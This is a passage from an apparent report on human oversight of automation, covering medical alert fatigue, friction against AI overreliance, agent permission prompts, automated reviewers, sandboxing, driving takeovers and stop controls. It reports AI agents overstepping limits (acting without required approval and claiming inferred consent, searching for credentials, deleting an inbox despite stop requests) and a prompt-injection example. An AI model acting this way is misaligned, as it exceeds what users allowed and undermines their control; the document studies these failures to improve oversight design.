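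It is also unclear whether the alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts influenced what clinicians prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The best estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of harm, with a plausible range from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. The alerts may still have a worthwhile benefit, but hospitals have installed them widely without good evidence of one.

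### Remedies and their costs

Hospitals have tried several ways to make alerts more useful, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | Real dangers make up a larger share of what people see | Some real dangers no longer trigger an alert |
| Tiered severity | Only the gravest alerts interrupt, and the rest appear as notes | People may never read the notes |
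| Snoozing | An alert does not return after someone has considered it | Circumstances may change before it returns |
| A required reason for overriding | People have to think about why the alert doesn't apply | It takes time, and people learn a stock reply |
| Hard stop | Nobody can go ahead without changing the order or getting special permission | A false alarm blocks the right action |

Cutting alerts can help, but many of those that remain may still be insignificant or overridden. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software raised an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign, the number fell by 75% and clinicians accepted more of them. But even if the centre removed only insignificant alerts, about two-thirds of the remaining 12 per admission would still have been insignificant.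 *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* reports that overrides remained common after hospitals had substantially reduced their alerts.

There is less evidence for the other remedies. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single hospitals have shown that tiering alerts and requiring reasons for overrides are feasible. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons for overriding, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about the clinician's thinking. Some hospitals have used machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber usually responds. That could be dangerous if a doctor habitually dismisses valid alerts, because the software would learn to hide them.

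A hard stop, like the interlocks that the FDA ranks above warnings, works even when the user isn't paying attention. But it needs a far more accurate trigger than an ordinary alert does. If the mailbox alarm triggered a hard stop, it would block about 55 harmless actions for each dangerous one, and the secretary would soon find a way around it. Designers should keep hard stops for rules with almost no exceptions, and provide an emergency route for those exceptions.

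### Wording and timing an alert

Timing affects whether people consider an alert. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One doctor wanted a single alert when all the blood tests were back, to avoid having to keep them in mind.

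The mailbox assistant should therefore wait until the secretary is about to do something risky. If it then shows "This message may be urgent. Continue?", she has to open the message to find out why, and "Continue" doesn't tell her what will happen. A better alert would read:

> You're about to archive an unread message from a new sender. It contains the words "allergic" and "from Monday".
> Open message / Archive unread

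The quoted words let her recognise most false alarms without opening anything. If she can judge an alert in five seconds instead of a minute, finding each real danger takes her less than five minutes instead of almost an hour. Better wording can make a mediocre alarm tolerable, although it can't help with the dangers the assistant misses. Users may assume that no alert means no danger, so the product should also list what it doesn't check.

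### Making people think before they accept

Doctors use cognitive forcing techniques, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such techniques also reduce overreliance on AI. They suspected that people seldom examine each recommendation and its explanation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general view of its competence.

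The researchers showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked without it, while others immediately saw its suggestion and explanation, in some cases with a confidence score. Three further designs added a pause:

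- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, and could then change it.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

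| Result for choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI without a pause | AI with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pauses reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without a pause and 67% with one. The pauses seem to have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad.

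The paper offers mixed evidence for the finding it is often cited for, that people liked the most effective designs least. Average ratings of trust and liking were slightly lower with a pause, but neither difference was statistically significant. People found the designs with a pause more complex. The main basis for the claim is that trust and liking were negatively correlated with performance when the AI was wrong.

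The dislike was clearest among participants who enjoy demanding mental work. They followed the AI's mistakes 77% of the time without a pause and 57% with one, but they trusted and liked the pauses significantly less. Among the other participants, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, but neither this drop nor the change in their ratings was statistically significant. A team that chose its design by user ratings could therefore reject a pause because the people it helped most rated it poorly.

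### Tests with language models and X-rays

The experiment with GPT-4o by Bo and colleagues tested two forms of friction besides the disclaimer. One highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The other made people work out the model's answer for themselves. On logic questions, the advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it, and when people estimated the number of beans, it left out the last step.

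On the logic questions, people rejected wrong advice 62% of the time with highlighting and 63% when they had to work out the answer, up from 44% with ordinary advice. But they also adopted correct advice less often, 52% and 58% of the time compared with 66%. These decreases were not statistically significant, and neither design significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance. In the bean task, leaving out the last step made people significantly more likely to ignore good advice altogether.

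Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it disagrees with users 100 times and is right 90 times. If people responded as they did on the logic questions, having to work out the answer would make them reject about two more wrong answers, but also about seven more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did roughly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

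Both designs slowed people down, and participants rated the advice as less helpful. People who saw highlighting also gained more confidence after a bad decision about whether to follow the advice than after a good one. The highlights marked words where the model's choice was uncertain, which may have little to do with whether its argument is sound. Everyone answered alone first, which is already a form of friction, so the results show only the effect of adding more. People who start with the AI's answer might benefit more from these designs.

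Researchers in Milan have tested friction on doctors, using AI systems that analyse X-rays rather than language models. In two experiments, 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. In one experiment, they gave their own diagnosis and then saw three similar past cases, two that supported it and one that did not, with no diagnosis from the AI. They changed only 16 of 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 and making five new mistakes. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be due to chance. No group received ordinary AI advice for comparison.

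In the other experiment, doctors saw the AI's diagnosis, then two similar cases, one the AI had got right and one it had got wrong. The researchers hoped this would make the doctors question the diagnosis. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Few doctors changed their minds, and those who did changed more often for the worse than for the better. Experienced doctors nevertheless rated the examples as more useful than junior doctors did.

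The same group asked 11 Swiss radiologists to compare an AI that named a single diagnosis with one that offered three or four, each with supporting evidence. The radiologists generally preferred having several, and rated the two versions about equally easy to use. So people don't always dislike friction, especially if it resembles how they already work. But the comparison did not measure accuracy, and the X-ray experiments show that doctors may value a pause that doesn't improve their diagnoses.

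### When to interrupt

The main objection to friction is that it wastes time whenever the advice was right, and that people will eventually switch it off. A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes to the secretary's work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and in some of them exhausted hospital nurses had avoided alarms or deliberately disabled them. But Ibrahim and colleagues observe that an interface with no friction can encourage overreliance by signalling that nobody needs to check.

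Buçinca and colleagues reply that a product should pause people only in the small share of cases where a pause is likely to improve their decision. Suppose five of the 100 answers are wrong, and three of those five are among the ten about which the assistant is least confident. Pausing only on those ten would take five minutes and give people a chance to catch three of the errors. This works only if the assistant is usually less confident when it is wrong, and people would still get no pause on the two errors it made confidently.

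A team can judge stakes more easily than doubt, because it can use risk analysis to identify the dangerous steps before anyone uses the product. The experiments support adding a pause at steps where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. They give little reason to expect pauses to improve decisions overall, so a pause before every answer is hard to justify. The same caution applies when an agent asks permission to act, because people can tire of those prompts too.

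For the school secretary, this might mean a pause only when the assistant summarises a message about a child's health. Before showing its summary, it could display the original message and ask her what the school needs to do, so that she has the evidence in front of her while she thinks. For a reply about lost property, the assistant should show its draft without a pause.

The team would also need to watch how the secretary responds over time. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers of hospital alerts to track response times, reasons for overriding and later safety problems, not just the override rate. If the secretary starts answering the health question with "noted" within two seconds, the pause is no longer making her think.

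## Asking permission before an action

Many products make an agent stop and show an approval prompt before it takes an action such as sending a school secretary's letters or deleting her files, so that she can allow or deny it. The prompt protects her only if she can tell what the action will do and is still reading the prompts when a harmful action comes up.

Asking about every action is one of several designs, and products often combine them.

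| Design | Who decides, and when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The user, before each action | She stops reading the prompts |
| Ask by risk | The user, before actions the designer has marked as risky | A harmful action looks routine |
| Approve a plan | The user, before work starts | The agent departs from the plan, or meets something it didn't cover |
| Standing rules | The user, once for each type of action | A rule is too broad, or only postpones the decision |
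| Model review | A second AI model, before each action | It misjudges what the user agreed to |
| Confinement | The designer or administrator, by limiting what the agent can reach | The limits block useful work, or leave valuable files exposed |

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tested in May and June 2026. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model that users could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, for example, users could set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it claimed to have inferred permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, users could give the agent access to a folder but could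 not withdraw it within the app, and old sessions kept the access when users reopened them. Vendors may have changed these details since, but a reviewer can check whether any product acts without approval when its settings require it, and whether users can withdraw access they have granted.

### How people answer hundreds of prompts

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe and, as with medical alerts, the quick answer is usually right, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

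Other evidence suggests that many people do stop reading the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code, so they were nearly as permissive as having no prompts at all. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Yet when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a harmless plan because the approach is poor.

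Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. People may overstate their own care, so the true share of careful readers could be lower.

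Some prompts give even a careful reader too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files or could be made to do so. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run. People chose to publish these reports, so the counts don't show how common each problem is.

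### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", its automated reviewer, which uses an AI model to decide whether to allow an action.

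The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. A product that required both to approve would therefore still have let through 110 commands, and the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

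This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a reviewer in place. They might read more carefully if the reviewer left them only a few prompts, or less carefully if they thought it had already checked everything.

People also did worse as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed level. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so some of the fall could come from differences between testers with short and long sessions. Showing fewer prompts would address fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why people approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

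The test has other limits. Anthropic designed it and sells the product that the results favour. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files or money at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the people or the reviewer would have blocked.

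In his blog post about the study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them safe. But he points out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak support for the experiment's result, because an AI model graded the harm and users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

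### How an automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. Most other actions go to the reviewer, a model that first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again, reasoning step by step.

The second look removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%. When Anthropic tried both on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. The sample is small, but the actions were real, whereas the study with paid testers used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

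The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those because an agent could generate a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. It also hides the contents of files and web pages from the reviewer, since they could include an attacker's instructions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The receptionist's request to "clear" a diary was similarly ambiguous. Only she knows whether she meant "cancel", so the reviewer has to guess. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites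 an independent test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

A designer could let the model judge whether an action is dangerous and ask the user whether she intended it. Anthropic's reviewer does this only to a limited extent. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

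In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. All the data above come from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer handles tasks outside it, such as those involving a school's letters or a family's bank account.

### When users write the rules

Yan studied everyday tasks of that kind with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan registered the main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable one after seeing the results.

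One group of users approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model either allowed each action or passed it to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" at the start for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
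| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, so every refusal in the second column came from a person. Its only effect was to remove eight prompts about necessary actions. The 53.9% can't be compared with Anthropic's 89%, because this model filtered prompts, while Anthropic's reviewer can block actions itself.

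People who wrote their own rules blocked the least because most of their rules only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were prompted about. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision, even though it looks cautious. The drawback is clearest for private information. None of the day's tasks required the assistant to read any, so "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without doing harm. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try to do, and "never" can also block actions that the user's tasks require, as it did 11 times across all the categories.

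It isn't clear why people who wrote their own rules approved more overreach. When prompted, they approved 67% of it, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Part of this gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, so more permissive participants answered them. The overall difference between these two groups remained significant after statistical correction, but the difference between own rules and model review didn't. Nineteen of the 35 people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

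All three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so a team that asked only about control would have missed the difference in what the assistant could do.

Narrower rules might help. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the product could propose a rule for that person and ask the user to confirm it. Confirmation matters because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Products can also offer rules that are too broad. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from the coding agent Codex requesting permission to replace a word in one file. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again" for the editing command, which can change many other files.

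### Why people did so much better in one study

People who approved each action refused 60% of the overreach in Yan's study but only 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, and neither experiment tested them separately.

In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad action, sometimes after more than 50 harmless prompts. Yan's participants had no other work to do and were told the job was like supervising a new assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, but the testers had to interpret a command. Yan had also asked participants beforehand how they would feel about an assistant making purchases or reading messages without being asked, which may have alerted them to these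 problems.

The two studies also measured different things. People can refuse the lounge pass simply because they don't want it, but they need technical knowledge to recognise a destructive command. Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many users might welcome such a call.

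Like Anthropic's testers, an office worker using an agent would probably be busy and rarely see a harmful request. The designer can do little about either, but she can control what the permission prompt shows.

### What a prompt should show

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

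In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the permission prompt contains no sign that anything is wrong.

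| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

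Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, added no facts to the log and only connected the relevant ones. Its further benefit is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests with either version.

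The ledger follows four principles:

- Restate the user's intent, in her own words.
- Show the exact action that will run, taken from the system's records and not from the agent's description.
- Combine the action and the relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
- Let the user check every claim, and show any gaps in the evidence.

A conventional prompt for the invoice example might read:

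> Allow the agent to use send_email?
> To: auditor. Attachment: report.csv
> Allow / Deny

Rewritten by the four principles, it could become:

> You asked for: "summary totals only".
> The agent wants to email report.csv to the auditor.
> This file was built from raw invoice rows. Sending it could give the auditor more than totals.
> Open report.csv / See where the rows were copied
> Send this file / Don't send / Make a totals-only file instead

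The prompt uses the words "built from" because the software has tracked the file's sources but hasn't determined what is still in it. The user can check by opening the file. The last button is an addition to the ledger's design. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach, and "Deny" alone doesn't show which the user meant.

The ledger's warning is only as accurate as the records behind it. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations. The volunteers always saw correct statements, so the study can't show whether people would notice a wrong one. They might trust a clear but mistaken summary more than a confusing log.

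The ledger also takes longer to read and leads people to refuse more safe requests. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are unsafe, and people respond as they did in the study. With the ledger, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests than with the short description, but they would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and spend almost five more hours reading. That may be worthwhile for sending confidential files, but almost certainly not for renaming documents.

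### Choosing when to ask

Even a well-written prompt may do harm if it uses up attention the reviewer needs for a later one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which a careful system should not run without approval. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of prompts, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to 20%.

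In a simulation with a limit of 25 prompts, asking permission for every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the important requests arrived. Asking about even fewer let more dangerous actions through again, because more of them ran unchecked. This pattern follows from the fatigue assumed in the simulation, so it doesn't show how many prompts real people can handle. Anthropic's testers also got worse with repetition, but they started at 17%, far below the simulated reviewer's 100%.

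Asking permission based on risk also requires someone to decide which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. Real reviewers may agree more or less. A team can avoid some of this disagreement by using the ratings in its risk analysis.

In a long task, the timing of each request matters too. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which treated confirmation as a scheduling problem. Its 48 participants preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end. This preference doesn't show that the checks prevented harm, but a simple calculation suggests why people might want them.

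Suppose an agent works for an hour and makes one mistake, which is equally likely at any moment and wastes all its work until the user's next check. If she checks only at the end, she loses an average of 30 minutes of work. Adding a check at the halfway point reduces the average loss to 15 minutes. With k evenly spaced checks, including the one at the end, the average loss is 30/k minutes. Going from four checks to five therefore saves only 1.5 minutes, which may be less than the time she loses to the interruption.

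The calculation applies to wasted work, but an action that nobody can reverse needs a check immediately before it, wherever it falls in the schedule. If the school's assistant is writing to 90 families about the museum trip, it could show the secretary one finished letter before it writes the rest. It could then ask once before sending, showing her the number of families, a link to the list and the text of the letter. It shouldn't ask her to approve each draft or each send separately.

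### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent usually works through its user's account. As Zhong and colleagues explain, a coding agent on someone's computer runs with that person's privileges, so it can open and change whatever she can. Asking for help with one folder doesn't limit the agent to that folder. Her privileges may be reasonable for an experienced employee who knows which systems to leave alone, but the agent receives all of them at once.

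Anthropic's records contain several examples. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. A third ran into a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials to use. In each case, the agent was trying to complete its task. The systems it reached would probably have allowed the action because the credentials were valid.

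It is safer to give the agent its own account, with access only to what the task needs. The school's mail system could let the assistant write to the 90 families on the trip list and nobody else. The assistant then couldn't email the whole school, so it would never need to ask the secretary for permission to do so. These permissions also have to stop the agent from granting itself more access. When an employee asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and the automated reviewer blocked it.

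Confining an agent can also make the remaining permission requests clearer. Suppose an agent runs a routine command to build a program, and a malicious component hidden inside tries to read the user's private login key. A request to approve the build command would look harmless. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that lets the command start but stops it before it reads the key and asks the user whether to allow that. It holds other changes in a separate area until the user reviews them, so she doesn't have to approve each one in advance. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

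These limits don't suit every task. In 41 of the 290 reports, a sandbox, which restricts the files a program can reach, either blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside it. Repeated requests to step outside the sandbox led some users to turn it off. YoloFS protects only files, so it can't stop a purchase or a message that has already left the computer.

Willison still draws the same practical conclusion from Anthropic's results. He describes a malicious software package that tells the agent to download another one before running its tests, and doubts that any automated reviewer could catch this. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The school can't go quite that far, because its assistant has to be able to send letters to families. Even with access to only the 90 addresses on the trip list, the assistant could send the wrong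 date to all of them, so the secretary still needs to read the letter before it goes out.

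## Handing back control, stopping and undoing

Suppose the secretary approves the letter about the museum trip with the wrong date and notices only after the assistant has sent 12 of the 90 letters. She needs to stop the other 78 and find a way to correct the 12. In a partly automated car, she might have to take the wheel as well as stop the automation. Taking over, stopping and undoing all depend on someone noticing a problem in time, and the time available can range from two seconds to a month.

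### Why people are slow to take over

A driver who has been steering knows where the other cars are and what she was about to do. If the car has been driving itself while she read her messages, she has to look up, work out what is wrong, choose between braking and steering, and put her hands and feet in position before she can act. Some of Bainbridge's control-room operators came in early because they also needed time to understand the situation before taking control.

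Most of the measurements come from driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results, and the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

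Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were about one second faster the second time they had to take over. In the few studies that compared types of request, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when alerted by sound or vibration than by a purely visual signal, which they can miss if they are looking elsewhere. Users can likewise miss an agent's request for help if it appears only in a minimised window.

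The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds makes takeovers look easier than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers may take much longer, and that the drivers who crash are the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A quick takeover can still be dangerous, for example if the driver brakes hard in front of a lorry. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where participants probably expected something to happen.

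Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. Larger time budgets added 1.35 seconds on average, and drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. These drivers may have been able to act sooner but had no reason to hurry, and Zhang and colleagues recommend studying ability and motivation separately. Later reviews of takeover experiments also found slower responses with larger time budgets. Early warnings can still be useful, since one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise associated longer budgets with better takeovers. The table converts some of these times into distances at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second.

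| Time | Where it comes from | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | Average in the 129 studies | 91 metres |
| 7 seconds | One review considered anything shorter too little for a fully distracted driver | 233 metres |
| 10 seconds | Another review considered this adequate, and UN Regulation 157 uses it | 333 metres |
| 19.8 seconds | Average with a 60-second countdown | 660 metres |

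UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver having to watch the road. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving and switch off any built-in screen she is using for something else. If she doesn't respond, it starts to slow to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request, though a severe fault can make it start sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, so a car can legally cover the 333 metres in the table before it starts to slow.

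The automatic stop matters more than the exact number of seconds, because no time limit suits every driver. An agent whose task has a deadline needs a similar fallback. Suppose the clinic's assistant is holding three appointments that will lapse at 4 p.m. and has asked the receptionist which patients should have them. The designer has to decide what the assistant should do if she is at lunch. It could ask another member of staff at 3.30, then leave the diary as it is if nobody answers. When there is no deadline, the assistant can pause, send a structured handoff message, and give her as long as she needs to catch up.

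### The 2016 Tesla crash

A takeover request works only if the automation detects that it needs help. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. Wang and colleagues report that Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and had given the driver seven visual and six audible warnings. These warnings told him to put his hands on the wheel. The car neither warned him about the lorry nor braked for it.

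He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, or less than four seconds per visual warning, so he may have held the wheel briefly after each warning, as the design allowed, and then let go. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he and the lorry driver had at least ten seconds to see and respond to each other. It also concluded that pressure on the steering wheel was a poor measure of attention, because people can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

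Many newer cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking. This is a better measure of attention, but carmakers have used it unevenly. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems, including how they monitor drivers and what they do when a driver stops paying attention. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. IIHS was rating the designs and didn't measure crashes.

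In another IIHS study that year, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Its warnings escalated less often as the drivers gained experience, partly because they learned to respond just in time and then return to what they were doing. The warnings changed their behaviour without necessarily making them watch the road. Users of an AI agent are likely to react the same way if they have to click "I'm still watching" every few minutes.

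The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers cars that need constant supervision, leaves responsibility with the driver. But being responsible doesn't make drivers better at supervising. When the 2016 crash happened, Autopilot had been on for longer than the half-hour limit on sustained attention in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited.

### What a stop control has to guarantee

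In February 2026, the OpenClaw agent that lost its instruction to wait for approval was working on the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. When it started deleting messages, she typed "do not do that", then "stop, don't do anything", and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but none of these worked, according to the Czech news item *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* on Root.cz.

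When the AI tool OpenClaw was wiping her inbox, Meta's AI Alignment director wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She ran to the computer running the agent and ended the process there, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* also reports. She called it a "rookie mistake". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which had made her overconfident.

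OpenClaw may have had a working stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that "stop" would have aborted the task if sent as a single word, and that she should repeat it if several tasks were queued. If that is right, the software recognised "stop" only when it was the whole message, and left longer messages to the model. A frightened user is unlikely to guess this, and nobody should have to send an emergency command more than once. A stop button would have avoided both problems.

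Other people have also had to stop a product without using its own controls. Wang and colleagues describe a man in Germany whose Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the police eventually entered his flat and unplugged it. The table lists what a stop control should guarantee and what happened when it didn't.

| Guarantee | What the designer has to build | What happened without it |
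|---|---|---|
| It reaches the running process | Ordinary software ends the task without waiting for the model to read a message | OpenClaw continued after three typed requests |
| It works from any device | A button in every app the user can give instructions from | Yue had to run to her computer, and the police had to unplug the speaker |
| It halts queued actions | One command also cancels scheduled and waiting tasks | An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
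| It reports what was already done | A list from the mail server or other system that carried out the actions | Accounts of how many emails Yue lost don't agree |

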